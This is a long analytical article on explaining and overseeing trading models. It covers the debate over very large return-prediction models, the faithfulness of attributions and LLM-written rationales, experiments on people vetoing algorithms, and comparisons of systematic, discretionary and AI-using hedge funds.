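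The choice of data may also have screened out some false signals, as requiring a reason is supposed to do. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 3,160 portfolios formed from the letters of companies' stock-market tickers. Those portfolios earned roughly nothing after the original sample, no matter how well they had performed in it. Anyone who refuses to search ticker letters because they don't describe a business, as accounts do, is already applying a crude rationale requirement. Accounting data, by contrast, contained many useful signals. Mining the years 1963 to 1980 alone turned up themes such as investment, debt issuance and accruals, in some cases decades before anyone published them.

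The 53% and the 51% are also hard to interpret because a real signal can stop paying once investors learn about it and trade it away. The strongest mined themes lost nothing on average from 1981 to 2004, but after that they earned only about 40% of what they had earned before 1981. A reason that correctly explained the past would not have prevented that decline.

### The case for very large models

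Those mined ratios were at least simple enough to read. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, makes the more radical argument that forecasts of returns generally improve as a model gets more parameters, even when the parameters far outnumber the observations. Bryan Kelly is head of machine learning at AQR, and the theory supports trading on models that nobody could explain input by input.

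Their main test predicts next month's return on the US stock market, above the risk-free rate, from 15 variables, including the dividend-price ratio, inflation, several interest rates and last month's market return. The method combines the variables using random weights, takes the sine and cosine of the result, and repeats this with new random weights until it has up to 12,000 variables, called random Fourier features. A regression then fits these features to as little as 12 months of returns. The size and sign of the forecast determine how much of the market the strategy buys or sells short. No economist could say why the cosine of a random combination of inflation and dividend yields should predict anything, so a strict rationale requirement would rule the model out.

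According to classical statistics, a model with 12,000 coefficients fitted to 12 observations should forecast very badly. Shrinkage avoids this by pulling the coefficients towards zero. In ridge regression, the model minimises its squared errors plus a penalty, equal to a chosen number z times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger z makes the coefficients smaller and the forecast more cautious.

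Some shrinkage happens even when z is practically zero. With 12 features and 12 months, generally only one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, and those coefficients may be enormous and produce wild forecasts. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. In a standard idealised case, the forecast error from fitting noise is σ²/(c − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and c is the number of features per observation, for c above 1. This error is ten times the noise variance at c = 1.1, equal to it at c = 2, and about a thousandth of it at c = 1,000, the ratio in the test. Error peaks when the number of features equals the number of observations and then falls again as features are added, a pattern called double descent.

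Kelly and colleagues also argue that small models almost certainly misrepresent the relation between predictors and returns. Nobody knows the true relation between interest rates and stock returns, for example, and it is unlikely to be a straight line. More features let the regression approximate the true relation, while shrinkage limits the damage from noise. Kelly told Bloomberg's Justina Lee that "this idea of preferring small, parsimonious models is a learned bias."

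They reported that the large models produced economically large and statistically significant gains on data not used to train them, and that the market-timing strategy beat holding the market. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) extended the claim to every asset class they examined, including cases with fewer than 20 observations and tens of thousands of predictors.

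### What the critics found inside the model

According to Lee, at least six papers had challenged the result by August 2025. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gives the most informative account because it shows what the model actually does.

Stefan Nagel, of the University of Chicago, starts from the algebraic fact that when a lightly penalised regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it trained on, in this case the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely each month's 15 predictor values resemble today's. Leaving aside one rescaling step, the similarity of two months is e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values. Similarity falls from 0.61 for months half a unit apart to 0.0003 for months two units apart.

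Given decades of data, a model like this could find past months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them, but this one has only 12 months to compare. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is nearly always the most recent one, and the forecast puts most weight on recent returns. The result is a momentum strategy, based on the same idea as the copper rule. When the predictors are more volatile, every past month is less similar to the present and the bets get smaller. Nagel closely imitated the strategy with weights that decline in a straight line, from 12/78 on last month's return to 1/78 on the return 12 months back, scaled down when the predictors are volatile. This simple rule accounted for most of the complex model's abnormal returns.

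Nagel tested whether the model had learned momentum from the data by altering the historical returns so that they tended to reverse instead of continuing. A model that learns from data should then have put negative weights on recent returns, but this one kept the same positive weights and lost money. In another test, he scrambled the predictors in a way that removed most of their forecasting content but preserved their slow movement and changing volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before.

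Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, add an intercept, which lets the regression fit the average return separately, and centre the predictors. Kelly and colleagues had done neither. With these changes, the large model's forecasts track the average of the last 12 months' returns. At the penalty that had worked best in the original study, the resulting strategy had a correlation of 0.97 with one that used only that average. When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty each month, it reached the maximum they allowed in 48% of months. The median model with 12,000 features had the flexibility of an ordinary regression with about 2.5 parameters, including the intercept.

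The large model also failed to beat the market consistently. At that penalty, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 from 1931 to 1974, against 0.46 for the market. From 1975 to 2020 it had 0.35 against the market's 0.56, and none of the versions earned significant alpha. Guo and colleagues also gave the model predictors from randomly chosen earlier or later periods, which contained no information about the month ahead. About two-thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the correct predictors.

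Jonathan Berk, a Stanford economist, objected to how the experiment measured performance. Each run draws new random weights, and the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws. Berk pointed out that an investor cannot trade an average of Sharpe ratios. When Daniel Buncic of Stockholm Business School instead averaged the forecasts across draws, as an investor could, and then measured performance, the advantage of bigger models disappeared. Nagel also cites Hasan Fallahgoul, who concluded that models cannot learn complex relationships from training samples this small.

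The weakness of return signals is also a problem for the claim that little shrinkage is needed. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that models of returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation. It cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that, with signals this weak, ridge regression beats a forecast of zero only when the penalty stays substantial.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They answer Buncic by arguing that averaging the forecasts of many small models amounts to building one large model, so his small models were complex after all. That seems right, but it also makes the benefits of complexity harder to test, because the simple alternative gets counted as complex. They dispute Nagel's account, arguing that changes in the predictors' volatility describe the model's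 behaviour better than momentum does. They also distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity and discuss the limits to what a model can learn from small samples.

The two sides may be closer on this last point than they sound, since everyone accepts that shrinkage can make a huge model behave like a small one. They disagree about whether anything useful remains after removing the average of past returns. For the 12-month market-timing model, the tests with altered data make it doubtful that much useful remains.

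This leaves AQR's stock-picking largely unaffected. A model that times one market gets 12 monthly returns a year to learn from, while one that ranks 1,000 stocks gets 12,000. Nagel thinks some of his argument carries over to picking stocks, but allows that a model comparing many companies may learn from a shorter history. Guo and colleagues tested only the market index. The dispute does weaken the idea that good results from an opaque model are evidence that it found something people had missed. In this case the model had apparently found momentum, one of the oldest trading signals, and outsiders took some time to notice.

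### Three things people call an explanation

A firm that says it can explain its trades could mean any of three things. It may have an economic hypothesis that someone stated in advance, such as "copper trends because investors react slowly to news". It may have an attribution, calculated afterwards with a tool such as Shapley values, that credits 60% of today's copper forecast to the three-month price change. Or it may have a rationale for the trade generated by a language model. Only the hypothesis can screen out luck in the way the worked example assumes, and only if someone really stated it in advance.

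Liu and colleagues tried to enforce that order on an AI agent by making it write down a formula, the direction in which the formula should predict returns, and an economic mechanism before seeing the result. Over seven rounds it made 280 proposals. Of these, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, and 38 added something to the others. Between six and nine survived the strictest tests. Correcting for the number of tests removed few of the 38. Most of the others failed when Liu and colleagues checked them against standard risk factors and 209 published anomalies, which showed that the agent had mainly found new ways to capture known returns.

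The share of successful proposals rose from 44% in the opening round to 78% in round six. Some of that rise may be learning, but the agent saw its earlier results from the same 1963–2024 data before each new round. At one point it predicted that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would do better, and the data strongly showed the reverse. The agent then decided that the intensity of research spending mattered instead and rebuilt the signal, which did well. A committee that saw only the last version would read a sensible hypothesis dated before its test, without knowing that the agent had already seen part of the answer. Man Group doesn't allow AlphaGPT to reverse an idea after the results, which guards against this problem within one idea, but it is harder to stop a failed idea from shaping the next.

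Deeper economic thought also showed no sign of helping. Proposals that offered a novel economic insight succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 74% for those that adjusted a measure for industry. These rates come from the agent's own training data, so they do not show which proposals would earn money later. Only 16 of the 38 stayed significant after 2010.

Attributions are more mechanical. Shapley values add up exactly to the model's prediction (measured from a baseline), so in that sense they describe the calculation faithfully, but they can still mislead. For the 12,000-feature model, an attribution would have divided each forecast among inputs such as dividend yields and interest rates. Yet when Nagel removed most of the forecasting content from those inputs, the strategy did about as well. A manager who read the attribution would have thought the fund was betting on the economy when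 it was following recent returns.

Language models are often used to turn attributions into prose, and they can get them wrong. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, trained a model to forecast stock returns from 30 characteristics and calculated how much each one mattered each month. They gave language models this evidence and checked the claims in the resulting narratives against it. When a language model had to work out trends from six months of raw figures, about 70% of its claims matched the evidence. When ordinary software did the calculations first and also listed which characteristics had overtaken which, the figure for the largest model rose to 99.6%.

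That is an improvement, and it takes little effort. But the 99.6% measures whether the claims match the attribution figures, not whether those figures capture why the forecast works. The check also covered only claims in a structured format, not every sentence of the prose. Kim and colleagues also tried adding comparisons with similar past periods. These did not make the narratives more faithful, but people rated them as more useful. A committee could easily make the same mistake and give the highest marks to the explanation that reads best.

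Kim and colleagues could at least compare the text with a correct answer, which is usually unavailable when an agent picks a trade itself. Liu and colleagues kept their agent's full reasoning and could show that some of its claims were right, such as the claim that two mechanisms it combined were largely unrelated. They still declined to infer from the agent's writing what had happened inside the model.

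A firm can roughly test whether an agent's stated reason drove a trade. If the stated reason for buying copper is a strike in Chile, the firm can delete the news of the strike and run the agent again. If the agent still buys copper and gives a different reason with equal confidence, the first reason probably did not drive the trade.

### What a reason is worth in a drawdown

In the earlier example, two and a half years of returning less than cash raised the odds that the strategy was broken, rather than unlucky, by a factor of only about 2.3. If the manager had put the chance at 20% beforehand, it would now be about 37%, which is too high to ignore but not high enough to justify closing the strategy.

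Suppose the manager then tests the copper signal's hypothesis by checking whether prices now adjust faster to news. Say this check gives a bad result 80% of the time if the strategy is broken and 20% if it is merely unlucky. A bad result raises the chance that the strategy is broken from 37% to about 70%, while a good result lowers it to about 13%. If the strategy's Sharpe ratio is either 0.5 or zero, its returns would take around 11 years, on average, to provide evidence that strong.

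All this assumes that the hypothesis is true. If somebody made it up to explain a lucky backtest, checking it reveals nothing about the strategy. The chance stays at 37%, but the manager will now believe it is 13% or 70%. A false reason is worse than none here, because it makes people confident in a wrong estimate when they are deciding whether to keep the strategy.

In Nagel's altered data, the large model kept betting on momentum after returns had begun to reverse. A manager who knew it was a momentum strategy would have checked whether returns still trended and quickly found the problem. One who thought it relied on dividend yields and inflation would have checked those, found nothing wrong, and probably kept using it. Knowing the mechanism would not have prevented the first losses, since a simple momentum rule would have lost money too.

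Attributions can help with the narrower problem of detecting sudden changes in a model's inputs. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work that tracks how much each input adds to a model's errors over time. If one input suddenly accounts for most of them, a data feed may have failed or a company may have changed how it reports a number. Staff would find it harder to notice that other investors had discovered a signal, because returns then tend to fall gradually. Liu and colleagues found that 17 of their agent's 38 signals were weakening over time.

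Reasons also predict how long a signal should last, and those predictions can be wrong. A return that comes from other people's mistakes should fade as they learn, while a return that pays investors for bearing risk has no obvious cause to fade. A risk-based explanation therefore gives a fund a strong reason to hold on through a loss, since the loss may be the risk that investors were being paid to bear. But the published predictors with risk-based explanations lost about 71% of their returns.

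## Experiments on people who can overrule an algorithm

A manager who has reason to doubt a trade must still decide whether to block it. Blocking trades raises returns only if the losses avoided exceed the profits missed by blocking winning trades.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a share p of the trades a model proposes lose L on average, and the rest gain G on average. A person vetoes a share a of the losers and a share b of the winners. Each vetoed loser saves L and each vetoed winner gives up G, so the average change per proposed trade is

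a·p·L − b·(1 − p)·G

minus whatever it costs to have trades wait for approval.

If 48% of trades lose (p = 0.48) and losses and gains are the same size (L = G = 1), the model alone earns 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 per trade. Someone who vetoes 22% of the losers and 18% of the winners saves 0.106 per trade and gives up 0.094, which raises the average to 0.052. If the two rates are reversed, the average falls to 0.012.

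| Losers vetoed | Winners vetoed | Average gain per proposed trade | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.040 | – |
| 22% | 18% | 0.052 | +45% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.032 | −11% |
| 18% | 22% | 0.012 | −66% |

The last column assumes that trades are independent, and allows for the fact that fewer trades mean less volatility.

The better judge vetoes only four more losers in every hundred than the worse one, and four fewer winners, yet earns more than four times as much. This is because the model's edge is only 0.04, the difference between 0.52 of gains and 0.48 of losses, and vetoes reduce those two much larger amounts.

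Vetoing at random loses money because the average trade is profitable. To break even, a person has to veto losers at 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, times the rate for winners. A better model raises that ratio. If 55% of trades won, it would be 1.22, and the person who vetoes 22% of losers and 18% of winners would add nothing. With the original model, this person would also add nothing if delay cost 0.012 per proposed trade.

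A shadow portfolio can show what the vetoes were worth, but slowly. A fund would need about 3,100 proposed trades to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that this person's vetoes did better than random ones. At 20 proposed trades a month, that would take about 13 years.

### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with about 2,400 people to test how people respond to seeing a model make mistakes. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory played the part of business-school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of several real students and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, some saw the model's forecasts and results, some did both, and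 some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and almost twice as large in another task, ranking US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen the model outperform them, who made up 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing people's larger errors mostly did not lower their confidence in people.

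A trading model would test people's patience more. Even a good model that wins 52% of the time has about a 44% chance of producing more losers than winners over 15 trades, so many overseers would see mostly losses at first.

People don't always distrust algorithms, though. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two sets of results may be compatible. In the student task, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves. That difference disappeared only after participants saw the model make mistakes. Similarly, staff at a firm could readily accept a new model until its first bad month.

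### Giving people a little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to keep people using the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked 288 people to predict 20 students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely.

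People needed only a little control over a model's forecasts to choose it. In a later experiment with 816 online workers, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by up to 2. Those with the 2-percentile limit changed forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

Participants who could make adjustments usually forecast better than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model. This doesn't mean that their adjustments improved its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's changes often made forecasts worse. In the airline task, people who could completely overrule 10 forecasts did no better than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, partly because some of them made large changes. The researchers concluded that limiting the size of changes may work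 better than limiting their number.

A fund could copy this by letting traders trim an order by up to 20% but not cancel it. Traders could then cut the $3 million copper order to $2.4 million but no further. In the veto example, the limit would reduce the worse judge's damage from 0.028 per trade to 0.0056, but it would also reduce the better judge's contribution from 0.012 to 0.0024. The limit makes most sense if the fund doesn't know which kind of judge it has, or if its staff would otherwise stop using the model.

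### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with subjects ranging from doctors to online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Differences are given in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

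The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's where the AI was better alone, but where people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

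The veto arithmetic helps explain the hotel-review results. Overruling a verdict either corrects an error or creates one. If an AI is right 73% of the time, a person has to overrule its wrong verdicts at 2.7 times the rate of its right ones just to match its accuracy. For the trading model that wins 52% of the time, the ratio is only 1.08. But there may be far fewer clues that a trade will lose than that a review is fake.

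More recent AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 420 papers by October. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The AI agents may have misread some studies, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's.

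The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Both findings are correlations across very different studies, but they suggest giving people a separate job instead of a say in the model's decision. For example, a person could check whether a company's accounts are reliable while the model estimates whether its shares are cheap.

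### Two tests with portfolios

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All of them bore the investment risk of their own workplace pensions, and a bonus depended on how their chosen portfolio performed in a simulation. After making a first choice, each participant saw an AI recommendation and could revise. Some, selected at random, received an aggressive portfolio from one OpenAI model, and others received a cautious one from another. Half of the participants also received a short written rationale.

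About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% made changes, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. The recommendations' influence was 41% with a rationale and 32% without, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that an explanation helps people judge a model's proposal, although a pension saver reading one paragraph is in a very different position from an investment committee.

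The advice changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on their portfolios' Sharpe ratios. Neither recommendation was clearly better than the other, so this result doesn't show that people wasted good advice. It was clearer that some had misplaced confidence in their own choices. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3% of participants.

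A person with good judgement should rely on a model more when the model has more information. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and others which found that people combining their own forecasts with an algorithm's hardly do this. They also cite a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus which found that robo-advice (which includes services that manage the portfolio for the investor) improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for people whose portfolios had been poorly diversified.

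Caner, Capponi and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*, used professional opinions, though only in a backtest. Once a year, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote rules for picking S&P 500 shares by company size, price relative to book value and recent performance. The human input was stock analysts' published ratings, which software converted into buy and sell signals. The combined portfolio used the shares on which both sides agreed or, if there were none, every share that either side had picked. Combining six statistical methods with three investment goals gave 18 ways of setting the weights.

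From October 2021 to April 2024, the highest Sharpe ratio from the model's picks alone was 0.61, according to the paper's text, although its results also include a portfolio at 0.62. Adding the analysts' picks lowered the highest ratio to 0.37. The S&P 500's ratio was 0.27. Caner and colleagues blame the drop on analysts' emotional and behavioural biases.

However, the analysts' picks improved all six mean-variance portfolios, which are designed to reach a target return at the lowest possible risk. The portfolio with the ratio of 0.37 was one of these, and its ratio without the analysts was only 0.04. So the headline result compares the best of 18 portfolios with the best of another 18, which used a different method and goal.

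The data also covered only 31 months, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.6, much larger than the gap of 0.24. In a separate test with a newer model, covering the six months from November 2023, adding the analysts raised the top ratio from 1.16 to 2.76. Adding them to a system that also used a second AI agent to read the news did more consistent harm, lowering the top ratio from 1.09 to 0.11 over the longer period and from 8.16 to 1.42 over the shorter one. However, a Sharpe ratio of 8 based on six monthly returns is unlikely to be repeated.

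The way the ratings were converted into signals may have caused some of the damage. Caner and colleagues describe software that adds up recent ratings, with higher numbers meaning worse opinions, and treats a big rise in the total as a sell signal. Unless it also adjusts for the number of ratings, several new "buy" ratings in one month could count as a reason to sell. The analysts also never saw the model's picks, so the backtest provides little evidence about what would happen if a portfolio manager could veto them.

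### What long periods of watching do to people

An overseer can also veto too little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Someone who approves every trade has a veto rate of zero for both losing and winning trades, so the fund earns what the model would have earned alone, minus the cost of waiting for approval.

That may do no visible harm until something rare goes wrong. Suppose one proposed trade in 1,000 contains a data error that would lose 50, in the units of the earlier example. Those errors would cost an average of 0.05 per trade, more than the model's edge of 0.04. If an alert person catches 80% of them, the fund still makes about 0.03 per trade. If the person has grown used to clicking "approve" and catches only 20%, the fund makes nothing on average. At 20 trades a day, such an error turns up about once every ten weeks,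 and the person finds none in between, so checking comes to seem like a waste of time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue" and connect it with an older problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its human operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. A trader who used to price copper by hand may notice when a model's copper forecast is absurd, but may no longer notice after five years of approving forecasts. A successor who has only ever approved them may never have learned how.

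Mitchell and colleagues review research that links long-term use of automation to weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities. Even experienced programmers sometimes treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they may rely too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. This is a position paper about AI agents in general, so we can't use it to estimate how fast a trader's skills fade. Its recommendations include training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and making them pause at important points.

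People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. A fund could ask its overseers to write down a view on a few trades each week before seeing the model's. This would give them practice, and the record would show whether their judgement was getting worse.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies, including some on the risk scores that judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking required, and that requiring it creates a false sense of security. Funds have one advantage over courts because they can see whether a trade made money, usually fairly soon.

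### Knowing something the model cannot see

The case for overriding a model is strongest when a person has information that the model's data lacks. A share split, for example, may make the price look as if it has halved. The person only needs to know why this particular forecast is wrong, not to be better than the model at forecasting returns in general.

Suppose a person has such knowledge about 5% of the trades, and those trades lose 60% of the time instead of 48%. Each one loses 0.2 on average, so vetoing them all raises the fund's average gain per proposed trade by 25%, from 0.04 to 0.05.

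But the other trades earn about 0.05 each, so four unjustified vetoes cancel the gain from one justified veto. If the person blocks 25% of all trades but has real knowledge about only a fifth of those, the benefit disappears. Overrides of this kind therefore work only if people can tell real knowledge from a hunch. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to think humans are better than algorithms at detecting exceptions to a rule, which might lead them to see too many exceptions.

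A firm could allow overrides only for listed reasons, such as a data error, a takeover or a trading halt, and require the person to name the fact the model lacks. "Copper looks expensive" would not qualify if the model already uses the copper price, but a strike vote in Chile might qualify if the model has no data on strikes. The firm could then compare each type of override with the shadow portfolio and drop the types that lose money. It would have to keep updating the list, since a model that uses news data may already account for the strike.

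### From students to traders

Most people in the algorithm-aversion experiments were students or online workers who had a few dollars at stake and had known the task for less than an hour. Professional traders have years of experience and may lose their jobs over a bad call, but it isn't obvious that this makes them better at overruling a model. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. In later work, Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight.

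The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. If the newer result is right, experiments on crowdworkers may understate how much AI can improve a professional's performance. Neither result shows whether professionals improve on a model that already performs better than they do.

A bigger difference is that the researchers in the aversion experiments knew their model was better than the participants, and it stayed better, so abandoning it was clearly a mistake. A fund cannot be sure that its model ever had an edge or still has one. A trader who stops trusting the model after a run of losses could be showing algorithm aversion or could be right. Veto logs from a live trading system can help distinguish the two, but only if someone also records what the blocked trades would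 have earned.

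## Comparisons of funds with more and less human involvement

Hardly any fund publishes a log of its overrides, so researchers have mostly compared whole funds. They sort funds by how much each relies on models or on people, then compare the groups' alpha. The results range from no difference to an advantage of about 6% a year for the funds that rely more on models. But most of these studies sort funds by whether they use models or AI, not by whether a person has to approve what the model proposes.

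### Rules against judgement

For *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey and colleagues started from 6,955 equity hedge funds and 2,182 macro funds, which bet on whole economies through bonds, currencies and commodities. They studied returns from June 1996 to December 2014. They classified a fund as systematic if its database description contained "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system", even as part of a longer word, and as discretionary otherwise. This rule is crude because a stock-picker who mentions a valuation model would count as systematic.

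They then removed the returns that eight known risk factors could explain. The factors covered shares, bonds and corporate credit, four simple trading strategies, and options that pay out when the stock market moves sharply. The appraisal ratio in the table is alpha divided by the volatility of the returns the factors don't explain, so it works like a Sharpe ratio for alpha. All figures are annual and after fees.

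| Type of fund | Return above cash | Alpha | Unexplained volatility | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds had three times the alpha of discretionary ones, but also twice the volatility. An investor who held 2.1 times as much of the discretionary funds would have had the same unexplained volatility and earned alpha of about 3.4%, which narrows the gap from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5. The original 3.3-point gap had a t-statistic of only 1.66, below the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. If the average gap and its volatility stayed the same, it would take about 26 years of returns in total to reach that threshold. Systematic and discretionary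 equity funds had almost the same alpha.

The macro result also depends on the choice of factors. Both kinds of macro fund tended to gain when share prices moved sharply. Options that gain in the same conditions lose money on average, so adjusting for this exposure adds 3.2 points a year to the alpha of systematic funds and 1.3 to that of discretionary ones. That difference accounts for 1.9 points of the 3.3-point gap between their alphas.

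Harvey and colleagues left out trend following in futures, the strategy behind the copper rule, because it became well documented only long after 1996. Leaving it out is fair to managers who found the strategy early, but it means that a fund that only followed trends could show alpha in this study. The systematic funds' alpha may therefore come largely from trend following, and it doesn't show that those funds gained by keeping people away from individual trades.

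All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, whose AHL unit runs systematic funds. They set out to show that investors' distrust of such funds was unjustified, but found only that the two kinds of fund performed about equally after the adjustments. They warned against inferring that systematic funds are intrinsically better.

Alpha varied much more within each group than between groups. A fund at the 75th percentile of its group had an annual alpha 5.9–10.5 percentage points higher than a fund at the 25th, so an investor could predict very little about a fund's performance just from knowing it was systematic.

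In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) tried a better way of sorting funds from the same database. The database already labels macro funds as systematic or discretionary, so they trained a language model on those labels. The model correctly classified 93% of the descriptions they had held back from training. They then used it on equity funds, which have no such labels to check against, and it classified 89 of the 260 funds in the "Quantitative Directional" category as discretionary.

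The final sample had 5,034 funds with at least 36 months of returns between 1994 and 2015. The paper prints alphas as percentages, but the figures are far too large for that and make sense as basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month. On that reading, systematic macro funds had higher alphas than discretionary ones by 21–31 basis points a month, or 2.5–3.8% a year, which fits the earlier result well. Among equity funds, the gap ranged from 1 basis point a month in favour of discretionary funds to 7 in favour of systematic ones, depending on which risk factors were used.

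Chuang and Kuan conclude that systematic funds are preferable, but some of their figures make this doubtful. Average annual Sharpe ratios were nearly equal, at about 0.47 for discretionary funds and 0.46 for systematic ones. After accounting for seven risk factors and correcting for testing thousands of funds at once, they found significantly positive alpha in 10% of systematic macro funds and 15% of discretionary ones. The median systematic macro fund had the higher alpha, so a few exceptional funds don't explain the difference. The systematic funds' returns were probably so volatile that even a good alpha was hard to distinguish from luck.

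### Four levels of automation

*Man versus machine* (Grobys, Kolari and Niang, 2022) separated funds that use AI from funds that follow simple written rules, which neither of the previous two studies did, and found a much larger gap. It sorted 826 hedge funds that mainly trade US shares into discretionary funds, systematic funds, funds that combine the two methods, and AI funds. According to the news site Such Science, the AI funds earned 0.74–0.79% a month from September 2006 to January 2021, while the discretionary funds earned 0.23–0.28%. Grobys and colleagues put the gap between the most and least automated funds at 0.5 percentage points a month or more. Over those 173 months, $100 would grow to about $364 at 0.75% a month and to $154 at 0.25%.

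Only 36 of the 826 funds were AI funds. *Artificial intelligence and hedge fund performance* (Niang, 2021), a master's thesis on the same sample, shows roughly twice as many systematic funds as AI funds near the end of the period. The sample had few AI funds in the early years, so a handful of managers could account for much of the group's early record.

In the thesis, Niang put a fund in the AI group if the data company Preqin's database recorded that it used AI, whether the fund was systematic, discretionary or both. A stock-picker who used AI for research could therefore count as more automated than a trend-following programme that runs without anyone's approval. Niang justified this grouping by claiming that Harvey and colleagues had found negligible differences among such AI funds, but they had only predicted that the distinction between systematic and discretionary funds would blur.

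If the AI field was blank, Niang counted the fund as not using AI. A fund that closed in 2009 may never have had a reason to fill in that field, so some failed AI funds could have ended up in the conventional groups. This would raise the measured performance of the AI funds and lower that of the conventional groups.

Backfilling can also inflate the returns in a database. Reporting is optional for hedge funds, so a manager may run a fund privately for two years, join only if the results are good, and then supply the earlier returns. Suppose that funds with no skill and 10% volatility join only if their returns over the first two years are above the median. Those two years will average about 5.6% a year above cash. If a fund then earns nothing above cash for four more years, its average over all six years will be 1.9% a year above cash, or 16 basis points a month. After 12 such years instead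 of four, the average over all 14 years will be 7 basis points a month.

Backfilling therefore inflates young funds' returns most, and AI funds were probably younger. Preqin reported that 23% of the systematic funds launched in 2019 used AI or machine learning, up from 10% of those launched in 2016 (Pai, 2020, *Hedge funds using artificial intelligence/machine have more than doubled since 2016*). Harvey and colleagues excluded backfilled returns, whereas Niang kept them and presumed the effect was negligible. Preqin only started its hedge fund database in 2007, so at least the 2006 returns must be backfilled. Still, the bias in the example favours the younger fund by 9 basis points a month, far less than 50.

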